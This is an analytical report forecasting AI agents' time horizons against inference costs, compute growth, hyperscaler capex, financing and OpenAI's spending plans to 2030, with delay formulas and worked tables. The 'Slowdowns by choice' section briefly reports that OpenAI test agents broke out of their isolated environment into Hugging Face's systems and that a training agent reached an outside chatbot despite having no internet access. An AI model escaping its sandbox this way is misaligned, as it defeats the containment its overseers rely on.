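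Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at release, so his analysis missed how quickly their capabilities became cheaper. It gave the example of o4-mini, which in April 2025 used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year. At the tenfold rate, a project that cost $50,000 when an agent first managed it would cost $500 two years later.

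It also gave reasons why costs might stop falling so fast. Developers cut costs partly by training small models to imitate larger ones, but models below a certain size probably can't be capable agents. Models trained this way also tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

The two positions are compatible if the newest agents are expensive for a while and then become affordable. What matters for a forecast is whether the delay is growing. If an agent is R times too expensive when it first reaches a horizon, and the price of its capability falls by a factor of d each year, the delay in years is

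L = ln R / ln d

A constant R shifts the date at which each horizon becomes affordable by the same amount, so the growth rate does not change. If R doubled and prices fell fivefold every year, the delay would lengthen by about five months a year, and the affordable horizon would grow about 30% more slowly than the measured one. The analysis with capped spending suggests that R had not been rising on METR's tasks, which favours Epoch AI's position.

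### The expenditure horizon

A newer metric, the expenditure horizon, also compares agent and human costs. METR (2026) argues that money is a more natural scale than time for comparing what people and agents spend. METR had already applied this idea to optimisation problems, where a score can keep improving. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human would make the same improvement. With a smaller budget the agent would improve the score more than the human, and with a larger one it would improve it less.

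METR tested the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR asked two leading contributors how long they had worked on six of their records, and had a language model estimate the effort behind every record. Together, these estimates implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

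METR then started six agents, each with a different model, from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and on chips for its experiments. Because timings vary from run to run, METR retested the improvements the agents claimed.

- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found nothing real, which gives them an expenditure horizon of $0.
- The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.
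- Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, at $3,300, with a speed-up of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a speed-up of about 1%.

At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. METR estimated that people had put about $250,000 of labour into the speedrun, and concluded that agents working alone had so far had a minimal effect on its progress. The competition's maintainer judged that about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be merged, but described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs".

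If an agent beats a human on a $1,000 budget, running it twice does not double the improvement. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once they have used those up, spending more adds little, so a larger inference budget can't make up for what the model is unable to do. Newer models seem to reach this limit at higher budgets. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 stopped improving at low budgets, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept making gains into the thousands of dollars, though each doubling of spending added only a similar amount.

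The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If human work to achieve a 1% speed-up costs $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR made only one long run per model. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup was wasteful, although it doubts that a cheaper one would have changed the horizons dramatically. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

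The metric also stops working once agents are good enough. It requires the gains from spending to shrink faster for agents than for people, so that the two curves cross. METR says that if the curves no longer crossed anywhere in frontier AI research, that would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

### Serving capacity and wide use

Even an agent that is cheaper than a human needs chips to run on. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that if performance relies on more inference, each copy of a model needs more compute, so a company can serve fewer copies at once. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity. The measure of capacity for running agents includes chips' memory and the connections between them as well as their calculation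 speed.

If frontier horizons keep growing about tenfold a year, as they have recently, and the inference needed to replace an hour of human work stays constant, a task at the frontier horizon will need about ten times as much inference each year. A 4.6-fold increase in inference capacity over a year would then support only about half as many of these tasks, though it could still replace 4.6 times as many hours of human work. If the inference needed per hour doubled over that year, the added capacity would raise the hours replaced only 2.3-fold.

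Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of inference. In the underlying analysis, Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models while everyday users moved to smaller ones, which it expected to catch up quickly with today's frontier. Supply is still large in absolute terms, and Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing capacity being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

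Slower growth in capacity would probably lengthen the delay between an agent reaching a horizon in tests and becoming cheap enough for wide use, but prices would still fall. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms, and the rest of the decline to cheaper hardware and competition. If prices fell threefold a year, o3 would take 19 months to break even on its 90-minute tasks, compared with 13 months at fivefold. A shortage could keep prices high for longer, because companies can charge more than their costs when customers compete for scarce capacity.

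## What limits compute and investment growth to 2030

Training runs, experiments and working agents all draw on the same supply of compute, and two rates set how fast that supply grows:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Compute growth and investment growth are both yearly multiples. A company that spends twice as much as last year on chips that do 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar gets three times the compute.

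Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses peak speeds from specification sheets and counts only the price of the chips, not the servers or buildings, so performance per dollar for a whole data centre may rise more slowly.

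The capital expenditure (capex) of the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Multiplying that 1.7-fold growth by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in compute per dollar gives compute growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also counted chips and found that the capacity buyers add each quarter has grown at about the same rate since 2024, down from about sixfold a year in 2023. The two results share some sales data, so their agreement is more a consistency check than independent confirmation.

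OpenAI has grown faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The table applies the same hardware rate to each case.

| Case | Spending growth | Compute per dollar | Compute growth | Share of growth due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity worldwide | 1.7× | 1.49× | 2.5× | 57% |
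| OpenAI in 2026 | 3× | 1.49× | 4.5× | 73% |
| Spending stops growing | 1× | 1.49× | 1.49× | none |

If spending stopped growing, purchases of compute would grow only as fast as hardware improves. Growth in the total stock would slow more gradually, because each year's purchases would still add to it. If spending stayed flat after a year in which the world's stock tripled, as it did in 2025, the stock would double in the first year, grow 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. Its growth would then slow toward 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which hardware improves.

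### Why lead times could slow spending

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that compute growth would slow long before investors reached the limit of what they could afford. Nobody knows how much revenue a thousandfold increase in compute would bring, and the increase would cost at least a thousand times more. They therefore expected investors to scale up in stages, checking the revenue from each stage before deciding on the next. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

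Each stage also takes longer as investment grows. Edelman and Ho estimated lead time, which they define as the time from planning a new model to deploying it, for each obstacle a lab meets as it scales up.

| What the lab needs | Compute investment | Lead time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero | Cloud companies take reservations hours or days ahead |
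| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months | Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Typical construction times |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Large US power plants have taken two to six years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | Equipment takes 12–18 months to arrive |
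| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | About three years of construction, plus permits |

One analysis estimates, as a best guess, that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. It values OpenAI's compute at more than $15 billion and assumes that this grows 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Longer lead times would delay the cluster to about 2035.

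A simple calculation comes close to both dates. Growth of 2.2-fold a year from $15 billion in mid-2025 reaches $1 trillion in 5.3 years. The calculation takes longer if each 2.2-fold increase is a separate round that starts only when the previous one has finished. Suppose the first round takes a year and rounds lengthen by a year for every tenfold increase. Each round then takes about four months longer than the last, because 2.2-fold is about a third of the way to tenfold on a logarithmic scale, and the 5.3 rounds take 9.3 years.

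The result depends heavily on the extra time per tenfold increase, for which Edelman and Ho give inconsistent figures. Their headline figure is a year, but their closing discussion estimates eight months and treats four months as plausible.

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Date of a trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|
| none | late 2030 |
| 4 months | early 2032 |
| 8 months | mid-2033 |
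| 12 months | late 2034 |

They add that lead times limit a lab's total compute more directly than they limit the size of its training runs. A lab could keep enlarging training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by taking compute from other uses. The compute shares reported for 2024 support this. If R&D compute grew 2.2-fold a year and training runs grew fivefold, a training share of 10% would rise to 23% after one year and 52% after two. In the third year, training would need more than all of the R&D compute.

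Edelman and Ho also gave reasons why they might be wrong. Investors may not have to wait for deployment if benchmarks get better at predicting economic value. Lead times can shrink, as xAI showed when it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a government willing to spend enough could shorten them further. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding. Robots and AI systems might eventually speed up construction and design. They still thought none of this would prevent a slowdown.

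Edelman and Ho give less attention to the assumption that each round of investment waits for the last to pay off. If companies place new orders before the earlier ones pay off, a longer lead time only postpones each delivery, and the trillion-dollar date slips by one year per tenfold increase, or 1.8 years in all, to the second half of 2032. Companies do order early. Axios explains in *AI's compute wars* (2026) that AI labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand they will have. Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that at the end of September 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $924 billion in purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These orders are a bet on future revenue, so the companies have chosen to accept the uncertainty that Edelman and Ho described, which remains.

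### The forecast against 2026

The slowdown had not reached OpenAI by late 2026. The power capacity of its data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from these figures that OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold in each of the two years.

Some of the gap from 2.2-fold arises because Edelman and Ho based their rate on OpenAI's spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. Compute grew faster than spending because each dollar also bought more of it. But spending growth itself has since risen from 2.2-fold to about threefold, although they had expected it to fall.

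An AI lab that rents compute can expand faster than the industry's total supply grows. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, and Epoch AI estimates that together they used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They could therefore expand by renting a larger share of the capacity that cloud companies had already built or ordered, in projects started years earlier. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI.

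This room for growth is limited. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which new capacity has been growing, they would reach 80% in about three years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's total. To keep up fourfold growth, worldwide spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of gross world product, and thinks that growth on that scale is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

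OpenAI's R&D compute has probably grown more slowly than its total compute. R&D took about 70% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but only about half of its compute in 2025, when serving users took the rest. If total compute quadrupled, R&D compute grew about 2.8-fold. These shares come from reported figures and could easily be off by several percentage points, but a forecaster who used the fourfold figure for R&D compute would still overstate its growth.

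The evidence on lead times is mixed. The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, compared with two to three years in Edelman and Ho's table. But Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 after planning about $50 billion. An executive said that outside suppliers had delivered cloud capacity late and that the company had not changed its plans, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*.

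### Chips, memory and power

Chip production was still growing quickly in the autumn of 2026. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips were also faster, so the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. Worldwide, Epoch AI found some signs that growth in new capacity had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July.

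Rising memory prices could slow compute growth. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If memory prices rose by half and chip prices rose in line with component costs, chips would cost about a third more. A year's 49% gain in performance per dollar would then shrink to about 12%. Chip makers might absorb some of the higher component costs, because their margins are large.

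Shortages can cancel out the gains from better chips for companies that rent compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's buying was the most likely cause of the 30% rise in compute prices in early 2026. While prices stayed high, a fixed rental budget bought less compute than before, even though chips had improved.

Power can grow more slowly than compute because newer chips do more calculation per watt. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Compute has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so compute per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year. OpenAI's figures for 2025 give almost the same ratio.

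With this ratio, fourfold annual growth in compute requires power to grow about 2.8-fold a year. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so it would need about 15 GW by the end of 2027, 117 GW by the end of 2029 and more than 300 GW by the end of 2030. The consulting firm McKinsey projects that worldwide demand for AI data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030, about half of what OpenAI alone would need, so OpenAI is very unlikely to sustain fourfold annual growth for the rest of the decade. OpenAI itself forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If it reached 12 GW by the end of that year, its power would have grown 2.5-fold a year and its compute about 3.6-fold.

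A gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as cited by The Information. At that price, the 10 GW or so that OpenAI wants to add in two years would cost its suppliers up to $500 billion. Oracle, one of those suppliers, plans to add 7 GW over the next few years and to have more than 10 GW by the end of its 2028 financial year. It expects capex to peak in financial years 2027 and 2028 and fall in 2029.

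### Capital

By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the whole year is $720–740 billion. The top of that range was $745 billion in July, and it fell only because Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion to allow for late deliveries.

Forecasters expect spending to keep growing fast in 2027, but at a lower rate than in 2026. The research firm TrendForce, as quoted in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, expects nine cloud companies in the United States and China to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from about $465 billion in 2025. It expects them to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%. Bank of America estimates that the large American cloud companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC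 News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX, which merged with xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026.

A 60% rise in spending and a 49% gain in compute per dollar would increase compute purchases about 2.4-fold, close to the recent trend. This estimate is rough because capex also pays for offices and warehouses, and because companies build data centres before the chips arrive.

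Until recently, the cloud companies could pay for all this from their own profits. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capex of five of them would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The results supported this projection. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had quarterly free cash flow (the money left after capex) of minus $45.2 billion, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, while Microsoft's was plus $18.6 billion. The four together were therefore about $27 billion short that quarter. Bank of America expects a shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027.

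Further growth now depends partly on lenders and shareholders. Five American companies issued $218 billion of corporate bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Investors reacted badly to third-quarter results, with four companies losing about $900 billion in market value and Alphabet's shares falling 13% in one session.

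Sources disagree about whether money is already the tightest limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's construction plans in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information argued that capital had become the main bottleneck because buildings and power take years to finance. Late deliveries to Microsoft support Epoch AI's conclusion for 2026, since the company underspent its budget because it was waiting for suppliers, not because it was short of money. But the October sell-off, which came after Epoch AI's analysis, makes the 2027 plans more expensive to finance.

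Growth in compute and investment depends heavily on whether AI revenue keeps growing. According to quarterly accounts, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39%. Revenue figures for the AI labs are less certain. Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Such figures scale up a short period's revenue to a full year, no auditor had checked them, and revenue that triples in a quarter is a poor guide to the following year. At the end of October, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which should provide more reliable figures.

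### OpenAI's plans to 2030

OpenAI's spending plans matter more than most because Whitfill and colleagues based their time horizon forecast on them. The forecast uses projections from 2025, and OpenAI has raised its plans repeatedly during 2026.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030, which it presented as a moderation. By late July the press was reporting $750 billion. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes the increase as meant to give OpenAI's models an edge in the competition for compute. In September the *Financial Times* reported that a July presentation, prepared for a computing deal, put the total at about $856 billion.

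Part of the 43% rise from OpenAI's February figure of $600bn to its July figure of $856bn could come from a wider definition. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the February figure covered compute, while the July figure covered "computing power and infrastructure".

The table converts all the totals into growth rates, assuming that OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, that its spending then grows by the same factor each year to 2030, and that compute per dollar improves 49% a year.

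| Source of the total | Total, 2026 to 2030 | Spending growth per year | Compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target, February 2026 | $600 billion | 1.45× | 2.2× |
| Press reports, July 2026 | $750 billion | 1.57× | 2.3× |
| Presentation, July 2026 | $856 billion | 1.64× | 2.4× |

OpenAI's compute growth would fall from about fourfold a year to about 2.4-fold even under the largest plan. Adding $256 billion to the total raises the yearly rate only from 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold. Growth would probably be faster in 2027 and slower towards 2030, because OpenAI forecasts a large increase in power by 2027.

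OpenAI has not yet signed contracts for the whole amount. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, estimates that the agreements it has disclosed will cost $614 billion through 2030, as 杨 (2026) reports in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The largest are with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and most run for five to eight years. Moerdler expects yearly spending under these agreements to peak at $184 billion in 2031. He assumes that every project goes ahead on schedule, so delays and cancellations would reduce his total, and new contracts would increase it.

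The plan also assumes that revenue will grow almost tenfold, from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. Over the five years, OpenAI expects to take in $840 billion, slightly less than it plans to spend on compute alone. Other costs of $262 billion bring the shortfall to $278 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. In May, OpenAI projected a shortfall of $305 billion. Stan explains that planned compute can rise while the shortfall falls because OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction.

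These projections are OpenAI's own, from a leaked presentation, and outsiders can't check them. If OpenAI kept to its compute plan but earned only half the planned total revenue, the shortfall would grow to about $700 billion. The company raised $122 billion in March, and the *Financial Times* reported that it is on course to use up that money by 2028.

### Slowdowns by choice

AI companies can also decide to slow down. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in training reached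 an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It restarted training on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

At a company meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, though the labs may find it hard to agree.

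The training pauses so far have changed how OpenAI uses its compute more than how much it has. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that during the autumn the company used a vast amount of computing power on agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses. In the week that Altman discussed a pause, OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, because heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had left it short of compute. Any chips that a training pause frees can go to paying users, and OpenAI's contracts for new chips continue during a pause.

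A short pause in training also causes little delay when compute is growing fast. A company that stops training for one month loses about 8% of that year's training compute. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it makes up the loss in about three weeks.

Slower releases may affect the time horizon more than lost compute. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company is holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra until they meet its safety standards, and its new requirements slow releases. METR's trend plots each model against its release date, so a longer wait before release makes the trend look slower, even if training compute grows as before.

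A long industry-wide pause would be different, because cloud companies build for the demand they expect. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest American spenders will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". As of November 2026, their plans showed no sign of a pause. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase.

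Safety concerns may already be affecting OpenAI's ability to raise money. The company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, but Altman said in September that concerns about AI safety would keep it from going public in 2026. Some experts suspect that OpenAI was also worried about how the market would value a company with such large losses. OpenAI plans to spend more than it earns until 2030, and the delay postpones one of its largest possible sources of cash.

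## How projected dates move if compute growth slows

Even under the largest of OpenAI's spending plans, its compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year to 2030, down from about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Time horizons would also grow more slowly if they follow compute as closely as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue. In their forecast, which uses an earlier OpenAI plan, agents reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach a one-month horizon at 80% success seven years later than they would if the old trend continued.

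The size of these delays depends on how much agents' time horizons still have to grow when the slowdown starts. Time horizons have grown a lot since 2025, so some of the published delays no longer apply.

### The forecast built on OpenAI's 2025 plan

Whitfill and colleagues started from OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They converted the dollars into FLOP, assuming compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. They also assumed that after 2030 compute would keep growing at the rate projected for 2029–2030. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. They applied their proportional rule to this path and compared the result with a trend in which compute growth never slows.

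Projected dates in the 2030s depend heavily on a single number, the growth OpenAI planned for the last year of its projection. Companies know least about the last year of a plan, and OpenAI has revised its plans several times since. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

The projected delays are longer for longer tasks and for higher success rates. A one-week 50% horizon arrives two years later, a one-month 50% horizon four years later and a one-month 80% horizon seven years later. The delays differ because a slowdown affects only the growth that comes after it. Agents get most of the way to a one-week horizon while compute is still growing fast, but almost all the growth from a week to a month happens during the slowdown, when each doubling takes longer. An agent's 80% horizon is several times shorter than its 50% horizon, so agents reach any given length at 80%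 later, and more of the growth needed to get there happens during the slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues also released a web tool for trying other compute paths. The user enters a path in FLOP or 2025 dollars, and the tool returns the matching path for METR's time horizon. It converts dollars to FLOP using the paper's rate of hardware improvement. The tool is useful mainly because the OpenAI plan in the paper is out of date. It otherwise uses the paper's assumptions, so it cannot show what happens if AI systems start to speed up research by themselves.

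### A rule for the delay

The effect of a slowdown also fits in one line of algebra. Suppose the horizon doubles every D months before the slowdown, and agents still need n more doublings to reach a milestone when the slowdown begins. At the old pace that would take n × D months. If compute growth falls to a fraction r of its former rate, horizon growth falls to the same fraction, each doubling takes D/r months, and the remaining climb takes n × D/r. The difference is the delay:

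delay = n × D × (1/r − 1)

The fraction r is the ratio of the new continuous growth rate to the old one, which equals the logarithm of the new yearly multiple divided by the logarithm of the old multiple. Halving a growth rate of 3.5-fold a year (r = 0.5) therefore gives 1.87-fold a year, not 1.75-fold.

If spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as hardware improves. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about what happens once companies can no longer raise their budgets, puts that rate at 1.4-fold a year. Another 2,000-fold increase in compute would then take about 22 years, compared with six years at 3.5-fold a year. The corresponding r is ln 1.4 / ln 3.5, or about 0.27. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49-fold hardware improvement a year gives an r of about 0.32.

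Projected dates slip much further when r is small than when it is moderate. The factor (1/r − 1) is 0.33 when compute growth drops by a quarter, 1 when it halves and 2.7 when spending freezes.

The published forecast behaves much like a sudden drop in compute growth to a third of its old rate, a slowdown almost as severe as a freeze in spending. If the drop comes when the one-month 50% horizon is two years away on the old trend, the rule's factor is 2 and the delay is four years, as in the paper. A one-week horizon comes about 14 months before a one-month horizon on the old trend, so it is ten months away and is delayed by about 1.6 years. Whitfill and colleagues report two years. The 80% milestone requires another 2 to 2.6 doublings, because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, so its delay is between 6.3 and 7 years.

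### A worked example

A convenient starting point is METR's May 2026 estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon, about 3.1 hours. That was well inside the range METR's task suite could measure, while the model's 50% horizon was at the edge of it. Reaching an 80% horizon of one work-month (167 hours) would take 5.75 doublings, and reaching one work-year (2,000 hours) would take 9.33.

The table shows when agents would reach each milestone at 80% success. It uses two starting paces, the long-run doubling time of seven months and a faster one of four months. It then applies three slowdowns:

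- compute growth halves in January 2029 (r = 0.5);
- spending freezes in January 2029, after compute growth of 3.5-fold a year (r = 0.27);
- compute growth falls from fourfold to 2.4-fold a year in January 2027 (r = 0.63), roughly what OpenAI's plan of July 2026 implies on average.

| 80% horizon | Doubling time before the slowdown | No slowdown | Growth halves, 2029 | Spending freezes, 2029 | OpenAI's plan, from 2027 |
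|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 7 months | late 2029 | mid-2030 | mid-2031 | early 2031 |
| Work-month | 4 months | early 2028 | early 2028 | early 2028 | late 2028 |
| Work-year | 7 months | late 2031 | mid-2034 | mid-2039 | mid-2034 |
| Work-year | 4 months | mid-2029 | late 2029 | mid-2030 | late 2030 |

For example, if agents' time horizons double every seven months, they will double 4.57 times in the 32 months from May 2026 to January 2029, and will need another 4.76 doublings to reach one work-year. Those would take 33 months at the same pace, but 67 months if compute growth has halved by then, which would move the milestone from late 2031 to mid-2034.

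At four-month doublings, the same slowdown adds only about five months, because agents complete eight of the 9.33 doublings before it starts. The work-month milestone doesn't move, since agents would pass it in early 2028, before the 2029 slowdown. The pace of doubling over the next two years therefore affects later dates in two ways. It determines when agents would reach those milestones without a slowdown, and how many doublings would remain for a slowdown to delay.

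A mild slowdown in 2027 can delay agents as much as a severe one in 2029, as the column for OpenAI's plan shows. At seven-month doublings, agents reach the work-year horizon in mid-2034 under either OpenAI's plan from 2027 or halved growth from 2029. At four-month doublings, they reach it a year later under OpenAI's plan than under halved growth, because the plan takes effect when they still have more than seven doublings to go.

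A forecaster who attributes the recent pace to a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning would project growth between the table's two paces. If the horizon doubled every four months until January 2028 and every seven months after that, agents would reach a work-year horizon in mid-2030. Halving compute growth in January 2029 would delay that to early 2032.

The table overstates the delays because better methods and new releases lag behind compute, so the horizon would respond late. If it responded six months after the slowdown began, each delay would shrink by six months with halved compute growth and by 16 months with frozen spending.

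The frozen-spending column also assumes that a company's compute growth drops to 1.4-fold immediately. That is about right for a company that rents all its chips at current prices on a fixed budget. A company that owns its chips keeps using the old ones, so its compute growth falls only gradually. If its stock had been growing 3.5-fold a year, the work-year horizon at seven-month doublings would arrive in late 2036 instead of mid-2039. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything, but often under contracts lasting several years, so they are probably somewhere in between.

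The starting point is also somewhat uncertain. The chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, not 3.1. Starting from four hours would remove a little over a third of a doubling, so the work-year date would come about three months earlier at an unbroken seven-month pace, and five months earlier if compute growth halved in 2029. In general, a slowdown multiplies the date shift caused by an error in the starting horizon by 1/r, because each doubling takes that much longer.

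### If returns to compute diminish

All of this takes the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute as constant. The test on Llama and Qwen models showed slight signs that it falls as compute grows, and Whitfill and colleagues reran their forecast to allow for this. They fitted

ln Y = constant + b × (C^ρ − 1)/ρ

where Y is the horizon and C is training compute. The elasticity is then b × C^ρ. When ρ is zero, the equation reduces to the power law in the main forecast. When ρ is negative, the elasticity shrinks as compute grows, and each further tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller factor than the last. Their estimate of ρ was negative.

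The forecast required two more assumptions. Training compute was taken to be a tenth of R&D compute, and the strength of the link between experiments and better methods was chosen so that the curve matched past horizons. The projected date for a one-week time horizon at 50% success then moved back by seven years instead of two.

The delay rule helps explain why the change is so large. The delay is the number of years of compute growth that agents still need at the old rate, multiplied by (1/r − 1), where r is the new growth rate divided by the old one. Diminishing returns raise the number of years, because agents need more compute to reach the same horizon, but they don't change r. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that their main forecast gives a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

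With a negative ρ, C^ρ falls towards zero as compute grows, so ln Y can never exceed the constant minus b/ρ. No amount of compute would be enough to reach a horizon above that ceiling, and the delay would be infinite. A slight bend measured on about ten open models is weak evidence for such a ceiling. The variant is better read as a reason to think the main forecast's delays could be too short.

Horizons measured since then don't show diminishing returns to compute either. They have grown faster since 2024 than a constant elasticity implied, although gains from reinforcement learning could have hidden diminishing returns.

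### The 2025 forecast and the horizons measured since

The slowdown has little effect in the first years of the forecast. OpenAI's planned compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028, so the forecast for 2026 is close to a continuation of the seven-month trend. Kwa and colleagues extended that trend to a one-work-month horizon in mid-2029, which implies a one-week horizon in spring 2028. The slowdown delays the one-week horizon by two years, to about 2030.

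In METR's November update, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a one-week horizon. Agents reached that milestone about a year and a half earlier than projected without a compute slowdown, and more than three years earlier than projected with one. Faster extrapolations were more accurate. Metavert's, based on the steeper growth since 2024, put week-long tasks by late 2026 and month-long tasks by mid-2027.

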